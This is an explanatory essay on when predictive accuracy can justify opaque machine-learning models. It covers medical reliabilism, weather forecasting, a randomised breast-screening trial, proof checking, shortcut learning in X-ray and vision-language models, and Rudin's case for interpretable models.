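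Breiman thought most statisticians mistook conclusions about their formulas for conclusions about the world. In one university study, a linear formula with gender and 25 other variables yielded a "significant" effect of gender on salaries, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether a linear formula suited the data. The usual checks would have been little help. When Breiman simulated data with seven inputs and a known amount of curvature, standard tests did not reject a linear formula until the curvature was extreme.

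Accuracy on new cases was harder to achieve by luck. Breiman had built the US Environmental Protection Agency a decision tree that detected chlorine in a compound from its mass spectrum, a chart of the weights of its fragments. The tree could draw on 1,500 yes-or-no questions. After training on 25,000 compounds, it was right 95% of the time on 5,000 others, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

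He also found that accuracy had a price. A random forest, in which many trees vote, usually made far fewer errors than a single tree:

| Task | Errors, single tree | Errors, forest |
|---|---|---|
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why." The diabetes figures suggest that choosing an interpretable model sometimes sacrifices very little accuracy, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that it usually sacrifices any.

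The second half of his advice is harder to follow than the first. Breiman once trained a small network 100 times on data with only three inputs, starting from different random weights each time. He got 32 solutions, all about equally accurate, but each gave a different picture of the data. Someone who wanted to "understand why" would have had 32 explanations and could not have used the test scores to choose among them.

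Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) shows that a false model can predict better than a true one. The expected squared error on a new case has three parts: noise that no model could remove, the square of the model's bias, and the variance that comes from estimating its parameters on limited data. Suppose self-employment truly adds $100 to a bank's average loss on a loan, but the bank has so few self-employed borrowers that its estimate of this figure has a standard error of $200. Including the estimate in the model adds 200² = 40,000 to the expected squared error for a self-employed applicant, while leaving self-employment out adds only 100² = 10,000. An economist who wants to know whether self-employment matters must still include it. With a hundred times as much data, the standard error falls to $20, and the true model predicts better.

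Which kind of model a person needs depends on the decision. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues, in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), compare someone who is wondering whether to take an umbrella with someone in a drought who is wondering whether to pay for a rain dance. The drought victim has to know whether dancing causes rain. The umbrella carrier only needs the chance of rain. If carrying an umbrella is a nuisance worth 1 point and getting soaked costs 5, it is worth taking whenever the chance exceeds 20%, and no meteorology would change that. In general, an action can pay off in two ways:

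change in payoff = direct effect of the action + (value of the outcome × effect of the action on the outcome)

An umbrella has no effect on the rain, so a forecast is enough to work out whether carrying one will help. Deciding whether to perform a rain dance requires knowing whether the dance causes rain, because it has no other use.

Many real decisions require both a prediction and knowledge of what an action will cause. A bank that lends at a fixed interest rate needs only to predict whether an applicant will repay. If it uses the same model to set the rate, it also needs to know how much a higher rate increases the chance of default. A model that has only learned who defaulted in the past cannot provide that estimate.

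### The argument from medicine

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) uses the name "reliabilism" for the view that tested performance can make up for a lack of explanation, and credits the philosopher Alex John London with first setting it out for medical AI. London's 2019 argument starts with what doctors already do. They prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for even longer, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

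London adds that relying on explanations has done harm in medicine. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop it from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Researchers had good reasons to expect beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a large American trial, those who took it with a form of vitamin A developed 28% more lung cancers than those who took a placebo.

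London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, a careful test is better evidence than a plausible account of why something should work. A hospital that picks the less accurate of two diagnostic systems because doctors can follow it will miss illnesses that the other would have caught. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless its defenders can point to a benefit that makes up for the missed illnesses.

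He also doubts that a readable model offers as much as it seems to. One hospital model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance that a patient would return. Anyone can read that association, but it doesn't tell the hospital what to change. Breiman saw how easily people assume a cause that a model doesn't give. He once showed a group of Colorado judges a decision tree of court delays in which one branch split off District N, where cases took longer. On his way out, he heard one judge tell another that the people in District N had been "dragging their feet", though the tree contained nothing about why cases there were slow.

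London would restrict even an accurate system to the task it has been shown to do well. He would also require data from varied hospitals, trials comparing the system with ordinary care, and continuing audits.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what entitles a doctor to believe an opaque system's output. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. On their account, computational reliabilism, the staff are entitled to believe a dose is right because it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that the process is reliable. Developers can compare its outputs with known solutions and experimental data, and check that a result does not depend on an arbitrary simplification in the model. The method may also have a record of earlier successes and failures, and experts may judge it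 sound.

They also argue that explaining an opaque program would help less than people think. The usual method is to run a second program, which produces a heatmap or a small decision tree, but then we need a reason to believe that the second program has described the first correctly. This is a fair warning about explanations that persuade by their looks. It is weaker as a general argument, because a person can test an explanation without knowing how it was produced. If the second program reports that a larger debt lowered an applicant's score, the bank can change the debt and run the first program again to see whether the score changes.

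Critics have found the position too loose. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that Durán and Jongsma first say reliability does not require transparency, and later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for it. Grote objects to Durán and Jongsma's formal definition, which requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give trustworthy results than a lucky unreliable one. If the older system was poor, even a slightly better one would count as reliable. *From understanding to justifying*, a later statement of the theory for forensic evidence, accepts occasional errors and even low predictive accuracy as long as the algorithm keeps producing outputs of scientific value, but a doctor would still want to know how many wrong doses that standard allows.

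An average can also hide poor accuracy for some patients. A system that is right for 95% of patients overall could be right for 98.9% of the nine-tenths who resemble its training data but only 60% of the rest. Staff who saw only the overall figure would greatly overestimate the system's accuracy for patients in the smaller group.

The comparison with aspirin also has limits. Grote notes that the results of a drug trial often carry over to other hospitals, while a learned system can fail at another hospital in the same city because its cameras or patients differ. One program for detecting eye disease had outperformed specialists in development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand left it with many images it could not grade. Véliz and colleagues add that reliability can decline over time. In their example, a cancer program learns to treat a doubtful scan as probable cancer when the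 patient lives near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may keep recommending unnecessary surgery for people from that area. Aspirin's mechanism stays the same whether or not anyone understands it. London's demand for repeated audits answers part of this objection, provided that someone notices when conditions have changed.

### Questions that accuracy does not answer

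A doctor who rightly believes a forecast may still not know what to do with it. Durán and Jongsma describe a program that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can accept the forecast and want to be safe, but they disagree about which risk is worse. Greater accuracy would not settle that disagreement unless it made the forecast nearly certain.

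Véliz and colleagues worry that an opaque system may hide value judgments. A program that recommends chemotherapy may rank a longer life above a less painful one without the doctor or patient being able to tell. Durán and Jongsma reply that the fault lies in offering only one option. The system could list several treatments with their risks and side effects and let the patient choose. This works well if the program forecasts survival and pain separately for each treatment, but less well if it outputs a single ranking, because someone else's priorities would already have determined the order.

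If a bank refuses a loan applicant and tells her only that its model is 95% accurate, she has no reasons to check or dispute, and she can't find out whether the model was wrong about her. Patients have no comparable complaint about aspirin, because taking it doesn't involve being refused anything. In some places, the law also requires banks to give reasons for refusing a loan.

*When the Algorithm Speaks First*, an article on AI in medical training, distinguishes relying on a bridge from trusting a colleague. A colleague can break a commitment and answer for it, but an algorithm makes no commitments. If a model's decision harms someone, the bank or hospital has to answer for it, and the model's general accuracy is a weak justification to offer the person it was wrong about.

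Scientists want more than accurate predictions because they also want to learn about the world. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that opacity alone does not prevent this. Two programs can compute 3 × 2 × 1 by different steps, one keeping a running product and the other postponing the multiplication until the end, but a climate scientist whose model needs that number can ignore the difference. She thinks "link uncertainty" matters far more, meaning a lack of outside evidence that the patterns in a model are the ones at work in the world. Such evidence exists for a network that recognises skin cancer in photographs, because dermatologists already know how a mole's appearance relates to the disease.

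Deep Patient, a network trained on the records of about 700,000 hospital patients, predicted 78 conditions, including schizophrenia, about 15% more accurately than rival models. Its predictions showed that medical records contain signs of future schizophrenia, but further research is needed to tell whether those signs have anything to do with the causes of the disorder.

Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* sets a stricter standard. To understand why a storm occurred, a person needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct, good grounds for accepting it, and the ability to reason with it, for example about what would have happened at a lower air pressure. A meteorologist with an accurate network can argue only that the network predicts a storm from measurements like yesterday's, so there was a storm. A conventional simulation includes the equations of fluid motion, which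 also explain how water flows through a pipe. The network may have learned something equivalent, but its users usually cannot tell whether it has.

Beisbart considers an apparent exception. Researchers trained a network on the orbits of the planets and then recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had already built Newton's second and third laws into the network and specified which pairs of bodies exert forces on each other. He calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

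Sullivan and Beisbart disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sullivan's melanoma case depends on having some idea of what the network responds to, since dermatologists' knowledge would not support the network if it were reacting to a ruler in the photograph. Beisbart accepts that a network can contribute to understanding once researchers know which of the relevant quantities it uses. On both accounts, a scientist can infer from a network's accuracy that there is something to explain, but must still explain it.

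### Weather forecasts and daily feedback

Beisbart opens with weather forecasting because networks have done so well at it. In 2021, a set of 32 networks came close to the forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose physics-based model is among the best in the world. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat that model on 90% of 1,380 measures. A year later, the company's GenCast, which produces a range of possible forecasts, beat the centre's equivalent on 97% of 1,320 measures. The centre has run its own learned model in its regular service since February 2025. It reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and estimated that a forecast takes about a thousandth of the energy the physics-based model uses.

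Forecasters can rely on these networks because they can soon check the predictions against the actual weather. A centre that issues four forecasts a day can compare nearly 1,500 a year with what happened, each at thousands of places. If a network starts to go wrong, the errors show up within days. The European Centre also runs its physics-based model alongside, so it always has a second forecast for comparison and as a fallback. Most users also need only an accurate prediction, because they are preparing for the weather and can't change it, as when a sailor checks the wind.

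Forecasters get the least feedback on the events that people fear most. Record-breaking heatwaves, for example, are by definition outside what the training data contained, and there are few of them to score. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the European Centre's physics-based model still predicted record heat, cold and wind better than GraphCast and other leading networks, a difference that an average over a thousand ordinary days would have hidden.

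The networks also depend on physics through their training data. GraphCast learned from 39 years of reconstructed global weather, which the European Centre had produced by combining observations with its physics-based model. GraphCast's builders needed very little meteorology because the data already contained so much of it.

### Breast screening and a randomised trial

A screening programme gets feedback much more slowly, since a cancer that a radiologist misses may not cause symptoms for a year or more. Researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University therefore ran a randomised trial, MASAI, with more than 105,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The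 system also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |

The AI group also needed 44% fewer readings. The first results could not show that the extra cancers were worth finding, since some tumours would never have caused any trouble. The researchers therefore followed the women for two more years and counted the cancers found between screenings. They reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. That difference could easily be chance, since the true ratio between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.65 to 1.18. But the researchers had set out to show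 that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse, and the results met that standard.

The trial could be informative without anyone explaining the network's scores. Chance alone decided which group each woman was in, so the groups were alike in other respects, including any the researchers hadn't thought of. The trial also measured how the software and radiologists performed together, so its results included the effects of doctors trusting the scores too much or too little. This addresses one of Grote's complaints, that better diagnosis in a laboratory may not benefit patients once doctors are involved.

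The result applies to one version of one system, used in one country by experienced radiologists. If the manufacturer retrains the network, or a clinic with different machines buys it, the old figures become weaker evidence. The trial also does not explain why a particular woman's mammogram got a 10. She needs an explanation less than the loan applicant does, because a high score does not settle her diagnosis. Radiologists look at her images, and if they remain suspicious, she has further tests that show whether she has cancer.

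### The Riemann hypothesis and a proof checker

Mathematics offers a stronger guarantee than either a track record or a trial. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines long, and reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take more than 23 years.

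The proof is nevertheless certainly correct. Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. For example, a rule might allow "B" to be added to a proof that already contains "A" and "if A, then B". A comparatively small program checks each step against the rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) confirmed it again, and also confirmed a shorter version, of 76,000 lines, that had appeared on November 25. At the same pace, someone could read the shorter version in about five weeks, though following the ideas might take much longer.

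Duede and Davey (2024) had already explained why a proof like this gives knowledge in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. They start from the four-colour theorem, by which any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to 1,834 cases, which a computer took over a month to check. Some philosophers concluded that mathematics had become an experimental science, because the result seemed to depend on a machine's reliability. Duede and Davey side with the philosopher Tyler Burge, who compared the computer to a mathematician's memory. The computer carried out steps that Appel and Haken understood and could have done themselves, given enough time.

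A neural network is different because nobody knows which steps it carries out. Duede and Davey imagine one that has never made a mistake about whether a map-like network of points can be coloured with four colours. If it approved all 1,834 cases, mathematicians would have strong evidence for the four-colour theorem, much as forecasters have for tomorrow's weather, but not a proof. If an opaque system such as Claude writes out a proof, however, mathematicians can verify it with a checker whose every step people understand. Their knowledge then comes from the checker, so Claude's record on other problems and the way it found the argument make no difference.

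Someone still has to confirm that the statement at the top of the Lean file is the Riemann hypothesis, because a checker would also accept a flawless proof of something else. That takes mathematical judgement, but the statement and its definitions are short enough to read. The certificate also doesn't show which ideas made the proof work. A mathematician who wants to use them elsewhere has to extract them, and the shorter version is a much better place to start.

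### Decisions without any of these safeguards

A bank has no proof checker for its loan model's decisions. It finds out when someone it approved defaults, but nobody finds out when someone it refused would have repaid. A model can therefore keep wrongly refusing the same kind of applicant for years without any effect on its measured accuracy. The bank could run a trial like MASAI by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but that would cost money and still leave each refused applicant without an answer about her own case.

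Astronomers face a harder version of the problem. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio dishes, gathers such sparse data about black holes that many different images would fit, and nobody can go and look. It also gathers data faster than researchers can analyse them, and its 2019 picture came from observations made in 2017. Neural networks could speed up the analysis. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that astronomers can rely on these networks without explanations only if certain conditions are met. The training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, including ones that current theory does not favour. Researchers should keep track of the assumptions they build in and first test each method on objects they already know about from other evidence. For less familiar objects, independent methods should produce the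 same result.

These conditions are demanding because a model that is accurate on familiar data can do badly on other data. Doboszewski and Elder cite a network trained on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. It could estimate the density of matter in the whole universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10%. It failed when the researchers gave it galaxies from a different set of simulations, and because the network was opaque, they could not easily tell what it had been relying on.

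## Checking whether accuracy rests on the wrong clues

The network that failed on unfamiliar galaxies may have relied on something peculiar to the simulations it learned from. Researchers use the word "shortcut" for a clue, such as a borrower's postcode, that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a good reason for it.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted risk factors. The AUC is the chance that a model gives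 a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On a second dataset, of 14,199 patients, the networks' AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

The project also tried a program that learned readable if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but it learned an alarming rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher. The rule described the data correctly because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

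Suppose 20 in 100 asthmatic patients would die if treated at home, but only 5 in 100 die in intensive care. The hospital's records show a death rate of 5%, because nearly all of these patients got intensive care. A model that predicts 5% is right about past patients, and it would also match further records from the same hospital. But if doctors used the prediction to decide whom to send home, they would send these patients home, and 20 in 100 would die. As Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, using the model this way would change the treatment that made its predictions true.

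The researchers knew how to repair this fault, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received especially intensive care, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but allowed the researchers to correct it by changing one weight. Caruana and colleagues only infer that the networks had learned the asthma rule, but the inference is reasonable because both of the readable methods had found the pattern.

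### Which hospital took the X-ray

An image network can find shortcuts that nobody listed among its inputs. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of the images from the other two sources. The researchers trained a network on NIH and Mount Sinai images together and tested it on new images from all three sources.

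| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the mixture than on either hospital's images alone. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs that the AUC compares in the mixed test, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A model can get all of these pairs right without using the lungs, by ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. When the researchers tried this ranking, its AUC was 0.861.

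The researchers also trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

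The mixed test, where the network scored 0.931, exaggerated its ability to detect pneumonia. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana was about the same as its score within Mount Sinai. To test this explanation for the drop, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on the mixture and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 on the mixture but only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the rise in the mixed score is clear.

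### Two models that tie at home

A test on images from the same hospital can't expose such a shortcut, as a simpler example shows. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays with pneumonia and 1,000 without, and its ward scanner prints a mark on 900 of the pneumonia images and 100 of the others. One model examines the lungs and is right 90% of the time at any hospital. Another answers "pneumonia" when the mark is present and "no pneumonia" when it is absent. It classifies 900 images in each group correctly, which is also 90%. Both models will score about 90% on new images from this hospital, however many the test includes.

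If another hospital's scanners print no mark, the second model answers "no pneumonia" for every image from that hospital and is right only about the healthy patients. On 100 of these images, half of them from patients with pneumonia, the first model should get about 90 right and the second 50. The first model would get fewer than 80 right in fewer than one such test in a thousand, so 100 images are enough to tell the two models apart.

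The original hospital could also find the fault using its own images, by scoring the models separately on the 200 where the mark is misleading. The second model gets all of these wrong, while the first gets about 180 right. But the hospital would have to suspect the mark before it thought to do this.

Networks for detecting Covid had a similar problem. *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* (2021) describes a network that learned to distinguish X-rays of Covid patients from normal ones. When the normal images in the test came from a different collection, the network still recognised 96% of the Covid images, but it also labelled almost every normal image as Covid, so its accuracy was 48%. Grote describes a study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee in which many accurate Covid networks relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders.

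A lower score at a new hospital doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. The patients there may be harder to diagnose, or the hospital may label its images differently. In Mount Sinai's labels, for example, an X-ray counted as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

### Training runs that tie and then diverge

In the example with the mark, the training data contained a good clue and a bad one that predicted equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source. The model a developer gets may depend on the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

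Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two parameters: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days people stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. If the observed rate is 0.3, β = 0.5 with D = 5 fits, and so does β = 0.4 with D = 10. Early case counts fit both versions equally well, but the first predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 40%. A doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious can choose between them, because D has a known meaning.

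The parameters of a large network have no such meanings, so the researchers looked for differences in behaviour. They trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies' standard scores gave little indication of which would do best on the pixelated images. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease also differed more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the ordinary test.

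How far a model relies on a shortcut can also depend on the random seed used in training. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 language models, differing only in their seeds, to judge how similar two sentences are, and all matched human judgements about equally well. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other jobs. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

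The asthma rule was a different sort of fault. It improved predictions on the hospital records, so any model that fitted them well was likely to learn it, whatever the random seed. With an underspecified training procedure, by contrast, one copy may have a fault that another lacks, so a good test result applies only to the copy that the developer tested.

### Erased lesions and swapped X-rays in 2026

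Current commercial models learn from far more varied data than these networks did, which might make them less likely to rely on shortcuts. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers took 219 medical images with a known lesion, such as a polyp, and used software to replace the lesion with plausible tissue. As a control, they also made a version of each image with the lesion intact and an edit of the same shape elsewhere. Each model answered the same yes-or-no question about every version, for example "Is there a polyp in this image?"

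The models were right on 83% to 89% of the images that still contained the lesion, but they also reported a finding on 41% to 62% of the images without it. Some questions asked about any abnormality, so a "yes" could have been correct if the patient had another one. When the question named a particular finding, the models still reported one on 38% to 54% of the images without the lesion. None of the models reported a finding when the researchers substituted a plain grey image, so the question's wording alone did not produce the answers.

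Two specialists checked 36 of the erasures and still saw the finding in 16. On the other 20, the models reported the finding 43% of the time, with a plausible range of 32% to 56%. Leftover traces of the lesions therefore explain some of the wrong answers but probably not all. The experiment does not show what else in the images the models were using.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, avoided the problem of imperfect editing by swapping whole X-rays between patients. They tested eight freely downloadable systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One system that received only the text got 55% right, outscoring two of the five systems that received both text and image. One of those two answered "yes" to every question. On a set of questions for which "yes" was always correct, the text-only system scored 92%.

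Four systems did use the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the researchers swapped in an X-ray that called for the opposite answer. A system that was bad at reading X-rays would also keep many of its answers, so this result alone does not prove that the four systems used shortcuts. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

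### What outcome tests can miss

Nobody had to follow an inference path to run these tests. Gurram and colleagues had access only to the commercial models' answers. Their results support the reply that better outcome testing is enough, since a shortcut should cause errors on a sufficiently varied test. Grote agrees that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. Developers could instead train on data so varied that the model is rarely given anything new, or remove the misleading clues from the data. He doubts either would be enough alone in medicine, where privacy rules limit the data and there are too many possible clues to remove.

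Testing at more hospitals also helps only if the shortcut fails at one of them. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax (a lung collapsed by air leaking around it) with a chest drain, so many X-rays with this diagnosis show a drain. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect drains, do well at every hospital, and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a study in which six models did better on X-rays with drains than on those without. The researchers could find this difference because they already suspected that models relied on drains.

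Rare cases are hard to test even when someone suspects a problem. Suppose one in 500 pneumonia patients is pregnant, and a model wrongly rates all of them as safe to send home. The pneumonia study's test set had 4,352 patients, so about nine would be pregnant. At the overall death rate of 11%, about one of them would die, which is far too few deaths to judge the model's estimate for pregnant women. A randomised trial could show the harm from sending these patients home, but it would need many more of them, and some would die because of the model's advice.

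Other faults appear only after a change that nobody thought to test. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A network could tell the two departments' images apart perfectly, but the researchers noticed the visible differences only when they looked through the images later. If a model relied on those differences, it could pass every test at the hospital and then fail when the hospital replaced a scanner.

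Training a model to pass a particular test may not remove the underlying fault. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on images from which lesions had been erased. In their main test, it then reported a finding on only 10% of the erased images and was still right on 85% of the images with lesions. But it did no better than the original model on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, in which only one frame of each pair showed a polyp.

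Someone who can read a model's rules may catch a fault before it harms a patient, as the researchers did with asthma, but only if they recognise that a rule is wrong. The readable model that later learned the same asthma pattern also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care, but they could not confirm this from the model. Someone would have to investigate how doctors had treated them.

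## Deciding whether a readable model would do as well

The pneumonia researchers gave up some accuracy to get a model they could correct. Their model was interpretable, meaning simple enough that a person can follow its calculation. Anyone choosing between an interpretable model and an opaque one needs to know how often interpretability requires giving up accuracy. There is little reason to accept an opaque model if a readable one predicts as well, but if the readable one predicts worse, somebody has to decide how many extra mistakes to accept in exchange for being able to follow its reasons.

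### How three readable models reach a decision

Suppose the applicant who earns 50,000 dollars and owes 30,000 has also been in her job for one year, paid one bill late in the past year, and rents her home.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. A bank's list might be:

1. If the applicant paid more than three bills late in the past year, refuse.
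2. Otherwise, if her debt is above half her income and she has been in her job for less than two years, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

The second rule applies to her, so the bank refuses. The full reason is also that the first rule did not apply. In a list of forty rules, a decision under the last rule would also depend on none of the previous thirty-nine applying, so a rule list is readable only while it is short.

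A scoring system adds up whole-number points for a few facts:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Debt above half of income | 2 |
| Less than two years in job | 1 |
| Late payment in the past year | 1 |
| Owns home | −1 |

She gets 4 points. A formula such as 1/(1 + e^(5 − points)) then turns the points into a risk of default, which is 27% for 4 points and 12% for 3. A bank that refuses anyone above 20% would turn her down now but approve her after another year in the job.

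A generalized additive model replaces the fixed points with curves. The curve for time in a job might fall steeply over the first two years and then flatten. Suppose everyone starts from −3, and the curves add 1.4 for her debt at 60% of income, 0.5 for her one year in the job and 0.3 for her one late payment. The total is −0.8, and 1/(1 + e^0.8) gives a risk of 31%. If she paid off some of her debt, her risk would fall a little straight away, whereas under the scoring system it would stay the same until her debt fell to half her income.

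In a plain additive model, each input has the same effect on the total whatever the other inputs are. Such a model cannot reproduce even the two-neuron loan network, in which raising a debt from 30,000 to 40,000 subtracts five points for someone who earns 50,000 but only three for someone who earns 20,000. To copy the network, an additive model would need an extra term for income and debt together, which a reader would see as a contour map instead of a curve.

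Short models that also predict well are hard to find. Older methods build a decision tree one question at a time, choosing whichever question looks best at that step, and can end up with 200 conditions where five would do. Newer methods look for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. A three-rule list that is wrong 34% of the time scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A ten-rule list that is wrong 31% of the time scores 0.31 + 0.10 = 0.41, which is worse. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS, a program that Cynthia Rudin helped to develop, uses theorems to rule out most of them without testing them. It found the best list for one set of criminal records in under a minute.

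### Rudin's case against the trade-off

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, where inputs such as a person's age are already meaningful.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. The list that CORELS found for Broward County, Florida, has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts that nobody else will be arrested in that time. The list wrongly predicted arrests, and failed to predict actual ones, at rates similar to those of COMPAS.

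The short list is also easier to fill in correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence for a claim about machine learning, though, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin thinks people could probably follow it if the company published it. The example shows that a court can do without a secret formula, but it doesn't compare a short list with a complicated learned model.

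Two of Rudin's cases suggest that a readable model can do as well as an opaque one. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box for predicting defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, which won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the readable and the opaque entries. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

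### The Rashomon set

Rudin explains these near-ties with the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given kind whose loss on a dataset is within a chosen margin of the best. If many different models predict about equally well, some of them are probably simple. For example, a slightly wiggly curve lies close to a smoother one, so if all the curves near it predict well, the smoother one does too. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which such simple models provably exist.

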